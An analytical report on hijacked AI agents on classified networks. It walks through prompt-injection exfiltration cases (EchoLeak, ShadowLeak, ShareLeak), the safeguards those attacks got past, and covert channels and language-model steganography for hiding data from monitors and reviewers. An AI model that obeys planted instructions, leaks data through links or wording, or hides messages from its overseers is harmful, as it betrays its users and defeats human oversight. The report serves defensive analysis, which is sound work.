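OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks but only 97.13 per cent of those hidden in outside content, the kind that threatens an agent that reads reports (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Direct attacks also succeeded less often than hidden ones against the earlier GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages come from different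 tests, so they don't show which company's model is safer.

Because the Pentagon is replacing Claude, the lowest published rates belong to models that the headquarters probably won't be using.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Repeated attempts can defeat a model just as they can defeat a filter. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance.

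The table below shows how far published results for real attacks depart from this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat both give success rates at several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat took its figures from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for a single attempt.

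| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Model in the February 2026 card, without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

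The formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success over a hundred or more. Some combinations of task and model seem to resist nearly every attack, so later attempts mostly repeat earlier failures.

This makes repeated attacks on a single agent less likely to succeed than the formula implies, but it gives much less protection when there are many agents. Suppose an attack works half the time on 2 per cent of agents and never on the others, for an average success rate of 1 per cent. A hundred attempts against one agent have only about a 2 per cent chance of success, because that agent is probably not vulnerable. One attempt against each of a hundred different agents has the full 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic's card gives the example of an attacker sending an email to a thousand inboxes. On classified networks,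 the equivalent would be a web article that many headquarters copy across for their own agents to read.

No public source shows how many attempts an attacker could make on a Secret network. Staff choose what to copy, and the attacker can't force them to take a particular article. But once they copy it, the attacker gets another attempt each time an agent opens it or a later search retrieves it from the archive. A model's output can vary between runs, so a text that fails once may work later.

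The AI Now Institute concludes from its own tests that nobody should use agents in national security, because models cannot tell untrusted data from instructions and no change to the model will fix this. "Cannot" is too strong, since current models ignore planted instructions in the great majority of tests. But the institute is right that no developer can guarantee they will, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved. Whether this rules out agents altogether depends on what a hijacked agent can collect, and the institute's advice doesn't distinguish an agent that can read one folder from one that can read a whole archive.

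### Searching across compartments

How much an agent can collect depends on the account it runs under. If the headquarters agent uses the officer's account, it can open everything the officer can. That may include several compartments, which the officer joined one at a time and is supposed to keep apart. An agent that searches them together puts their contents into one input, and nothing inside the model keeps them separate. A detail from one compartment can then appear in a summary meant for readers of another, even without an attacker.

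A shared account is worse. Administrators may find it convenient to give an agent one account for the whole headquarters, but that account needs the combined access of everyone it serves. If three officers each belong to a different compartment, the account can open all three, so planted text in a report that one officer submits can make the agent retrieve material that officer isn't allowed to see. The officer could also get it by asking, unless other software checks each request against the officer's own access list.

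Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, raised the same problem in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). He now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for AI systems to search. In his example, an analyst who covers Iraq has no business reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. Using an assistant that could reach everything, the same analyst might ask for the real names of every American source in some part of Asia. With such an assistant, Raymond said, "compartmentalization goes out the window".

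Raymond sells part of the remedy, so has a reason to stress the danger. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, has no product to sell and described the same difficulty. Harding, who studies defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that an assistant given enough information to do its job "knows too much". She guessed that only one or two hundred people in the intelligence community care deeply about the question.

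German describes a remedy in which each analyst's assistant has a separate library. The assistant searches the library for relevant passages and gives them to a commercial model that was not trained on them. Many such systems also erase the questions and answers when the session ends, which would stop a hijack from carrying over through stored conversations. The Iraq analyst's library contains no classified documents about China, so neither a curious question nor a planted instruction can make the assistant reveal one. This protection is much stronger than training a model to refuse, because it holds even when the attacker controls every word the model writes.

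Restricting an assistant to one library does not protect what is inside that library. A hijacked assistant can still collect anything about Iraq, including details that only some of the analyst's colleagues should see. These libraries index documents by meaning as well as by keyword, which helps an attacker as much as an honest analyst. The headquarters agent is hard to restrict because its summaries are valuable mainly for the older reports they draw on, and narrowing its library removes some of those reports.

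### Secrets made from harmless facts

Access lists protect documents, but some secrets are not in any single document. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not already disclose. Officials call this classification by compilation.

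For example, suppose a unit cancels leave for its divers, a port orders fuel for an unusual number of small boats, and a supply office asks for maps of one stretch of coast. Each fact could properly appear in an unclassified message, but together, with dates, they could reveal that an operation is coming and roughly where. Similarly, several Secret facts might together reveal something whose disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage.

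People have always been able to make such connections, but reading takes time. An analyst who reads 10 reports can compare 45 pairs, while an agent that reads 500 has 124,750 to draw on. Nearly all of those pairs will reveal nothing, and a model may miss connections that matter or invent ones that don't exist. Even so, the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of documents, and finding connections is one of the things analysts want an agent to do.

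A hijacked agent can analyse material for the attacker as well as collect it. An insider who copies files still has to study them, or give them to someone who can. Planted text could instead instruct the agent to answer a question, and the agent might draw on dozens of reports to answer it in a sentence or two. No one has published a test of this on classified material, so any estimate of how well current models would do it relies on their ability to summarise and connect ordinary documents.

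The normal marking rules don't catch unclassified facts that become secret when combined. An agent that carries over source markings, as staff do, would mark a paragraph unclassified if every fact in it came from an unclassified line. Classification guides sometimes list particular combinations as secret, but only designated officials may make those decisions, and they can't rule in advance on every combination an agent might produce.

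This could also happen on the unclassified network without an attacker. An agent there might combine controlled unclassified information from several offices into something that should be Secret, which that network is not allowed to hold. The risk depends on how widely the agent can search. In April, German reported that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, could not search secure databases outside its own platform, which limits what its agents can combine. A user can still upload the documents one by one, and each upload would comply with the rules.

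## Links, tool calls and messages as ways out

Researchers have shown three main ways that hijacked agents in commercial products can send the secrets they collect to an attacker. The agent can write a web address containing the data into its answer, and the program that displays the answer then contacts that address. It can also contact the address itself with a tool, or send the data in an ordinary message. The best-documented example of each is a flaw that researchers reported privately and the vendor then fixed.

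### Links and images: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a question by searching the user's emails, files and chats and passing the most relevant passages to a language model. Only an organisation's employees can use it, but the mailbox it searches also contains mail from strangers. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data through Copilot by sending one email, a flaw they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

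The email contained instructions worded as if for the employee who received it. They took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and its search returned the email along with internal documents. To make the search likely to return the email, the researchers made it long, with sections on many ordinary office subjects. The model then followed the instructions to take the most sensitive information in its input, attach it to a web address, and put that address in its answer as the location of an image.

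The employee did not have to click anything, because browsers load images automatically. When a browser displays an answer that includes an image from another server, it sends that server a request containing the image's full address. The stolen data in the address therefore ends up in the server's log, even if the server has no image to send back. The employee would see at most a broken picture. Marketing companies use the same automatic loading to learn who has opened their emails.

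The researchers got past four Microsoft safeguards that should have prevented this. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it passed the email, which read like office correspondence and never mentioned an AI. Copilot deleted outside links and images from its answers, but missed those written in a less common syntax. The browser followed a content security policy, a list of the servers from which a page may load images. The researchers' server was not on the list, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the browser reached the researchers' server through Teams. Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, which would have pointed to the email, but the email included an instruction not to.

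The link filter and the list of servers were fixed rules, so Microsoft could close each gap once it knew about it. The classifier and the citations depended on how a model interpreted text, which no single correction makes reliable.

Ravia believes that no setting available to an organisation's administrators would have stopped the attack. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, describes two reported changes. Copilot now removes the kinds of links and images the researchers used when they appear in incoming outside mail, and administrators can stop it from using outside communications in some circumstances. The second change protects better because it keeps hostile text away from the model, but Copilot then misses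 outside mail that an employee may need.

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Both used the same formula, and the record published by GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, shows where they differ. They agree that the attack was easy, needed no password and exposed a great deal of data, which gives a score of 7.5. Microsoft also judged that an attacker could alter some data, and that the damage spread from the faulty component to something under separate control, which the formula calls a change of scope. The change of scope alone would raise the score to 8.6. Microsoft's view of the scope seems better, because the danger was that a stranger's email could reach files that Copilot could open and the stranger could not.

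Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft said so when it disclosed the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the same assessment three days later. Fortune (2025) called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, which is slightly generous because an employee still had to ask Copilot a question and the search had to find the email. The headquarters agent opens every report that arrives, so an attacker would not need to wait for a question or a search.

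Repairing individual flaws has evidently not closed this route, which reappeared a year later. In June 2026 The Next Web described SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw found by the security company Varonis. When the victim clicked one link, Copilot's search opened with the attacker's instructions already entered, and Copilot put data from the mailbox into an image's address. Microsoft fixed that flaw on its servers too. In August it patched another flaw that Varonis had found, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

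### Tool calls: ShadowLeak

An agent with a browsing tool can contact an attacker's server without help from the user's browser. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes such a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and connected accounts before it writes a report. Radware's researchers connected it to a Gmail inbox and sent that inbox an email with instructions in text too small or pale to notice. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read both the planted email and a genuine one from the personnel department. It then opened a web address on the researchers' server that included an employee's name and home address.

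In EchoLeak, the request left from the employee's own browser, where the employer could in principle record or block it. The ShadowLeak request left from OpenAI's data centre and never passed through the employer's web gateway, device monitoring or browser settings. An investigator would have found no trace of it in the company's logs, and the user saw nothing on the screen. Radware reports that products often load images only from a short list of trusted sites, but that it saw no comparable limit on the addresses this agent could open.

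The agent refused the first versions of the attack, and sometimes it searched the web for information about a suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers could read parts of the model's reasoning and ask it which tools it had. They kept changing the email until it worked in every test, but they did not state how many tests they ran.

The model did not consistently refuse to send personal details to an unknown address, so repeated attempts could succeed. The software that ran the request also failed to protect the details, because the model had changed their form and the software did not recognise them. A rule limiting which addresses the agent may open does not depend on the model's judgement or on recognising the data.

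Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. According to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT could then open an address only exactly as given, and would refuse to add anything to it even when told to. This stopped the attack from sending stolen data in text added to an address. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that Radware nevertheless found a variation called ZombieAgent, which OpenAI patched on 16 December.

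Anthropic's Claude had a similar rule. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its own search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul built a site that offered Claude a series of ready-made links. None of the links contained private data, but the order in which Claude chose them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetches. Engineers call signalling hidden inside permitted traffic a covert channel, and it is much harder to close than a route in which the data is visible in the request.

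### Messages: ShareLeak

Many companies want agents that can answer correspondence, and such an agent can send data out in an ordinary reply. An agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio might read each form a customer submits, look up the customer's records and email a reply.

A flaw called ShareLeak let an outsider type instructions into a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and forms. The AI agent would then follow them and email customer data to the outsider, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to do anything. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the flaw with a score of 7.5, an official fix and no known exploitation.

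The email did not need to be disguised as a link or an image, and an email can carry far more data than a web address. It does pass through the company's own mail server, which keeps a record that can help the defender. But the record shows an authorised agent sending an email, which the agent does all day, so the recipient's address may be the only unusual thing about it.

Capsule, the security company that found ShareLeak, found a similar flaw in Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce. Anyone could put instructions in a company's public form for prospective customers, and the agent would email out the company's sales leads. Salesforce fixed the reported case and made agents' emails require a person's confirmation by default (Claw Times, 2026). According to TechTarget, critics objected that requiring confirmation undermines the agent's autonomy.

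People approve dangerous requests too readily, as the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's August study did. An outgoing email is easier to judge than most requests, though, because the address alone may reveal the theft. A clerk who sees customer records going to an unknown address has good reason to refuse. At the headquarters, the address doesn't help, because the partner's version always goes to the correct recipient and only its contents could be wrong.

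Some products skip the confirmation when an agent writes to its own user, who can already see the data. Such a message is safe only if the program that displays it is also safe. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in May 2026 that Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, asked permission before it emailed other people but not before it messaged its user. Those messages could include outside images, so opening one could send data out in the same way as EchoLeak.

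### When the permitted destination is the way out

A list of permitted destinations is the obvious way to block all three routes, but such a list can fail in more than one way. EchoLeak got past one because a permitted service forwarded requests.

Willison recounts two cases in which agents restricted to approved domains could still leak data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's API. PromptArmor showed that planted text could make the agent upload files there under the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them. Salesforce's list of approved domains included one whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received data from Salesforce's agent. Salesforce corrected the list and added Trusted URLs, a control that stops its agents from producing links to domains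 not on the list.

A list of permitted servers restricts where data can be sent, but not who can read it there. An attacker with an account on a permitted server can therefore collect the data without a forbidden connection. On a classified network, thousands of people have accounts on the same servers, so this weakness matters more there than any flaw in how Copilot displays images.

Willison most trusts controls that ordinary software enforces the same way every time, without asking a model. That is the main attraction of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the mode removes some functions and isn't meant for everyone, but is worthwhile for people whose work or data puts them at higher risk. Staff who handle secrets are in that group. Willison notes that Lockdown Mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings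 do not reliably prevent data theft.

### The same routes on a classified network

Researchers found all of these flaws in commercial products. Nobody has published a test of the same routes on a classified network, so the table below is inferred from how such networks operate.

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak sent data to servers on the internet, so neither attack would work unchanged on SIPRNet. But the damage an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions around it, as Matsuoka argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). An agent on SIPRNet has tools that reach other people and machines, some of them outside the network.

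| Way out | How data would leave | Who could be at the other end | Setting that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links and images in answers | The user's browser requests an address that contains the data | Someone who runs a server on the same network, or can read its logs | Display answers as plain text, with no automatic loading |
| Internal email and chat | The agent sends a message or adds a recipient | A cleared person without need-to-know, or an intruder in that person's mailbox | The agent only drafts, and software limits recipients to people who may read every source |
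| Shared folders | The agent saves a file where other people can open it | Anyone with access to the folder | The agent can write only to the requesting officer's private folder |
| Tickets | The agent adds private details to a support or task record | The person who filed the ticket, or support contractors | Read-only access to the ticket system |
| Products released to partners | A detail from a source document appears in the releasable version | The partner government's staff, and anyone spying on them | None that preserves the agent's full function; a separate session with only releasable text comes closest |
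| Software and logs that leave for maintenance | Code, an error report or a log contains classified text | The vendor's engineers, or an intruder in the vendor's systems | Keep agents' logs and code on the network, and bring cleared engineers to them |

Displayed images are a weaker route on a classified network than on the internet, because the attacker would need to control a server inside the network and would then probably have simpler ways to steal data. But the classified version of a product may still have the commercial version's mistakes. The image list that Ravia published from commercial Copilot contains storage addresses under domain names that Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds use, which suggests that the two versions share some configuration. Fixes may also reach the classified version later, because Microsoft could repair commercial Copilot on its own servers in one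 step, while an isolated cloud needs a separate update.

If the headquarters agent runs in a classified cloud, its requests to other servers start in the cloud operator's data centre, as in ShadowLeak, and may never cross the headquarters' own gateway. The operator may have the only record of them, so a headquarters that intends to investigate leaks would have to arrange access to the operator's logs in advance.

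Internal email and chat give an attacker more choice of recipient. PromptArmor notes in a guide to securing Copilot Cowork that the agent sends mail under the user's identity, so a colleague would see a message from an officer they know. The colleague might be the insider who planted the text, or might be innocent but have an agent that reads the message and its hidden instructions. Requiring the agent to produce only drafts deals with the obvious cases. The recipient limit, which allows messages only to people who may read everything the agent has opened, deals with the rest, but it gets stricter as the agent opens more restricted reports. If 400 people may read one report and 60 may read another, a summary of both can go to at most 60, and to fewer if the groups only partly overlap. After opening a dozen restricted reports, an agent may be able to write to almost no one except the officer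 who asked.

A hijacked agent can also leak data by saving it to a shared folder. This is harder to notice than sending it, because the attacker only opens a file in a place they visit every day. It is probably the easiest method for an insider with an ordinary account. If the agent can write only to a private folder, an officer has to move each summary to the shared one. This takes a little time, but a person who knows who uses the shared folder then decides whether to share each summary.

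An attacker can use a support ticket both to plant instructions and to collect the stolen data. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses an example from the security company General Analysis. A customer files a ticket that contains hidden instructions. A developer then asks a programming agent to list recent tickets. The agent, which has full access to the company's database, copies a private table into a reply on the ticket, where the customer can read it. Supabase, whose database connector made this possible, recommends read-only access, which prevents the agent from posting the reply.

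On a Secret network, the customer would be anyone who can ask the help desk for assistance, and the agent would be one that sorts requests with an administrator's permissions. Read-only access would also make this agent less useful, since much of its appeal is that it can answer and close tickets. A compromise is to let it reply but give it access only to the records of the person who filed the request.

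Software and logs are easy to overlook as ways out because people don't think of them as documents. An agent's log may contain everything the model received, including text from each secret report it opened. If the agent fails and the vendor asks for the log, that text could leave the network even without an attacker. Code can leave too, for example when a team repairs a program with an agent's help and returns the corrected version to an unclassified archive. An attacker using this route would need access to the vendor or the archive and would have to wait for a repair, so it suits a patient intelligence service better than a criminal. The logs can't be deleted because investigators need them to trace a hijack, so they have to stay on the network, with the same classification as the most secret document they contain.

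The partner's version is the only entry in the table whose route no setting can close without stopping the agent from doing its job, because the document the agent is asked to produce is itself the route out. Administrators can close the other routes by removing a convenience, and the agent still produces its summaries. The nearest equivalent here is to draft the partner's version in a new session that contains only paragraphs already marked for the partner, so that planted text has nothing unreleasable to put in the draft. A person would then have to rewrite the other paragraphs for release.

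If the headquarters lets the agent handle those paragraphs too, the disclosure officer becomes the main safeguard. Reading the draft is not enough, because a stolen detail could look like any other sentence in a routine report. The officer would have to trace each statement to its source and check the source's markings, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The cross-domain guard that handles the draft next receives only the finished text.

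## Covert channels and how much they can carry

A disclosure officer who traced every statement in the partner's version to a releasable source would catch a sentence taken from classified material. But a hijacked agent could still leak information to a reader who knows what to look for, through how it words each true statement and when it submits the draft. Security engineers have worked on leaks of this kind since the 1970s. Closing every such channel is usually impractical in a working system, so they also learned to calculate how much information each one could carry.

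### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but it might still pass the data it is working on to the program's owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly produces wrong results that the customer can notice, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

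Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. The program might store data somewhere its owner can read it, such as a file. It might misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, because the owner has to receive a copy. Or it might vary its load on the computer while another program, run by the owner, measures the changes in performance. Lampson called only this last category "covert", because the channel was never meant to carry information.

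The partner's version of a report resembles the bill in Lampson's example, since somebody outside has to receive it and the agent decides part of what it contains. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Stopping the leak entirely would take a much stricter rule, under which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel. The customer might, for example, work out the bill from the vendor's published terms. A headquarters could follow this rule for the time and length of each release but not for the wording, because if it could specify every word, it would not need the agent. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less strict option of limiting the channel's capacity.

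### Storage channels and timing channels

Engineers now use "covert" more broadly than Lampson did. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers (the Orange Book), defines a covert channel as any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of a system's security policy. By this definition, a hidden signal in the wording of an approved release is also a covert channel.

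The Orange Book distinguishes storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, one process directly or indirectly writes something that another can read. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) gives an example from the Unix operating system, which refuses to delete a folder that still contains files. A secret process can leave a folder empty or put a file in it. An unclassified process then tries to delete the folder and learns which the secret process did from whether the deletion succeeds, so it receives one bit without opening anything secret.

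In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a shared resource and another notices the change in response time. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a timing channel that arises whenever data moves up to a more classified system. The sender on the low side wants an acknowledgement that the data arrived, and a hostile process on the high side can signal by varying the delay before each acknowledgement. Removing acknowledgements would close the channel, but the sender would not know whether data had been lost. The paper proposes a device that stores each message and acknowledges it after a partly random delay.

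The headquarters agent could use either kind. The wording of a draft would be a storage channel, and the time the draft reaches the partner would be a timing channel.

### The Orange Book's limits

The Orange Book treats a covert channel as "high" if it can carry more than 100 bits a second, about the speed of many computer terminals of the time, on the grounds that a system shouldn't be called secure if it can leak data as fast as an ordinary device prints text. It accepts channels below one bit a second in most settings, because slowing a channel down often slows the system for honest users too. It also recommends that administrators be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

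The 1993 guide explains how to apply these limits. Developers search for channels, estimate the maximum rate of each one, and then eliminate it, slow it down or record its use. They deliberately estimate high, assuming that the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves, lose no time coordinating and suffer no interference. On one Unix-based system, the folder channel had an estimated maximum rate of about 0.5 bits a second, and another channel that exploited a table of files had one of about 48. Channels used in parallel can carry the sum of their rates.

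Developers can slow a channel down by adding random noise or delays. The guide cites a system that made the clocks its programs could see less precise, which reduced performance by five or six per cent. Audit records may show that somebody used a channel, but generally not what data went through it, because the sender can encrypt it first.

The guide acknowledges that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and one bit a second, and it gives two examples to show why the right limit depends on the secret. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images and has a channel that carries 10,000 bits a second. Each image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so an attacker would get at most 18 in an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection. The guide considers this threat negligible. In the second, a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that each last for an eight-hour session. A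 channel of only 0.1 bits a second would leak a key in under 11 minutes and leave the attacker most of the session to use it. The guide suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits a second for that system.

### How many bits a choice can carry

An engineer finds a channel's capacity by counting the different outputs the receiver might see. Since *k* bits can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities, a receiver learns at most log₂(*n*) bits from seeing which output arrives when the sender can choose freely among *n* permitted outputs. A paragraph with 1,024 acceptable wordings can carry 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

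*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) contains a proof of this ceiling for computer programs. A program reaches it only if the secret fully determines the output and every output is equally likely. The same counting applies to an AI agent that picks one of *n* options. The ceiling is useful because it doesn't depend on how clever the planted text is or how badly the model behaves.

When a form has several fields, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add up. Suppose the headquarters replaced its free-text release with a form on which the agent picks one of 16 regions, one of four levels of urgency, one of three levels of confidence and a date in the next 30 days. That gives 16 × 4 × 3 × 30 = 5,760 possible forms, and

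log₂(16) + log₂(4) + log₂(3) + log₂(30) ≈ 4 + 2 + 1.6 + 4.9 = 12.5 bits.

Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 21 such forms. Each form's capacity is lower if the rules forbid some combinations, and it includes the information the form is supposed to carry. If the disclosure officer knows the correct region and date, the agent can't change them without making a visible error. It can only hide data in fields where more than one answer would look reasonable.

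The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate of the channel. At one bit a second, a 256-bit key takes 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. A 3,000-word memo has about 18,000 characters, or 144,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and takes 40 hours. The table also includes a 300-character summary of the memo, and shows how many 10-bit choices of wording it would take to leak each secret.

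| Secret | Size in bits | At 100 bits a second | At 1 bit a second | At 0.1 bits a second | Number of 10-bit choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | Instant | 1 second | 10 seconds | 1 |
| Encryption key | 256 | 3 seconds | 4 minutes | 43 minutes | 26 |
| 300-character summary | 2,400 | 24 seconds | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 240 |
| 3,000-word memo | 144,000 | 24 minutes | 40 hours | Nearly 17 days | 14,400 |

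A limit on speed protects a long memo much better than a short key. Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone is a poor measure of danger because it describes the long-run rate, and an attacker may only need a short message. They imagined a channel in which each use takes twice as long as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in the first 15 units of time. They proposed using capacity together with a "small message criterion", which would specify how long a message a system may leak, in how much time and how accurately.

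If the headquarters agent sends the partner 20 releases a day and hides 10 bits in the wording of each, it leaks 200 bits a day. That is about 0.0023 bits a second, less than a fortieth of the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. At that rate, a 256-bit key would still get out in less than a day and a half.

### When the sender is a language model

These rules were written to guard against Trojan horses, programs with a hidden purpose that someone had installed on the secret system. An attacker who hijacks an agent does not need to install one, because the organisation has already installed the model.

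Free text also gives the sender far more choice than a bill or a folder. Ten independent choices between two equally good phrasings give 1,024 possible wordings, and a page contains many more than ten such choices. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured the entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a message is, of a small open model's answers to general questions. The answers, from Llama 2, averaged about 1,270 characters and 780 bits of entropy, which in theory is enough to hide three 256-bit keys in a reply that reads like any other. An agent summarising a report has less room, because the report fixes most of the facts, whereas Llama 2 could also choose what to say.

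Because a hijacked agent can analyse what it collects, it can shorten the secret before sending it. A Trojan horse of the 1980s had to send a file or a fixed part of it, but an agent could send only the name of the town an operation is aimed at, which takes 10 bits if there are a thousand possible towns. The table's bottom row is therefore a poor guide to what a patient attacker would try.

Linguistic steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, and language models have changed it a great deal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods and 60 countermeasures. Among other shifts, it describes one towards methods that need only instructions to a model and no changes to its internals. These are the relevant methods for an attacker who can plant text but cannot modify the model.

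Experiments confirm that models can do this, with varying reliability. In one, which Matsuoka describes under the name TrojanStego, researchers trained models to hide 32-bit secrets in normal answers. The receiver recovered the secret correctly 87 per cent of the time, and more than 97 per cent of the time after comparing three answers. Human readers had difficulty telling the altered text from ordinary text. This attack required tampering with the model itself, which is much harder than planting a document, and the tampering may not last. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that after further harmless training on about 1,500 examples, a compromised model no longer delivered any complete messages, and after 7,000 its hidden bits were no more accurate than guesses. Further training would not help against planted text, because the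 instructions arrive with the document.

Where the model has not been tampered with, the receiving end may be the weak point. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) tests sending and receiving separately, using ordinary software to check whether the message is in the text before asking a second model to extract it. The second model had trouble extracting some messages that were there. A foreign intelligence service could read the signal with its own software instead of a model, so a test that only measures whether two models can communicate may underestimate the leak.

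None of these experiments involved an agent hijacked by planted text. The planted text would have to tell the agent how to signal as well as what to look for, which would make the text longer and more likely to attract attention. The agent would also have to follow the scheme accurately while doing its normal work.

### What lowers the ceiling

A hidden signal conveys nothing unless the receiver sees the output that carries it. For a system without randomness, *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) counts only the outputs that the receiver can observe. If the agent's drafts go only to a cleared officer who writes the release from scratch, the partner sees none of the agent's wording. If the officer instead corrects only a few sentences, the signal in the others survives. The reader in the partner's government must also know the code in advance.

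Even when the right person reads the text, the capacity is only an upper limit. It assumes that the sender uses every permitted option equally often and never makes a mistake. A sender that makes mistakes has to repeat data or add error correction, which uses up capacity. According to the 1993 guide, interference from other programs could cut the rate of typical channels by up to about 75 per cent, though developers could not rely on this reduction.

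Paraphrasing removes much of what remains. Roger and Greenblatt built the strongest hiding schemes they could, then had a second, weaker model rewrite the text. They were studying models that hide their reasoning from supervisors, but rewriting disrupts a message to an outsider in the same way. Under the right conditions, at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text survived. At that rate, sending the 256-bit key would take about 14,000 words.

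Paraphrased answers to general questions scored 8 per cent lower in quality. A paraphraser also has to keep the facts, so it can't remove information encoded in the sender's choice of facts or examples. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-4 to hide messages and GPT-3.5 to rewrite them. Both are long obsolete, and the researchers warned that a wide gap in ability between the two models could make paraphrasing degrade the text too much. Light editing is a weak substitute. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* found that receivers could still read most of the hidden signal when they had to start partway through a message, and concluded that a defence needs significant paraphrasing.

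Fixed formats give a firmer limit than paraphrasing, because the bound on a form holds against any sender, while the figure for paraphrasing covers only the schemes that have been tried. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this limit in an agent they built at Microsoft, ranking the model's possible answers by how much information each type can hold. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice from a fixed list carries a known amount, but free text has no fixed bound. However, a form can express only what its designer thought of, so a partner who needs a report explained may get little from four fields.

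The remaining control is the number and timing of releases. If the headquarters sends them at fixed hours and in a fixed order, the partner learns nothing from when each one arrives. A daily quota then limits how much their content can leak. Twenty releases of 300 words, paraphrased as thoroughly as in Roger and Greenblatt's tests, would carry about 110 bits a day, so leaking the 256-bit key would take between two and three days. Twenty of the hypothetical forms could carry at most 250 bits a day, so the key would take just over one day. The forms look worse only because their figure is a guaranteed maximum. To bring either figure to zero, the headquarters would need noninterference, a property under which nothing the partner sees depends on the secrets. Until then, it can change its keys more often than a channel could leak them, but it can't change the name of a source.

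## Why guards between networks may miss a leak made by an agent

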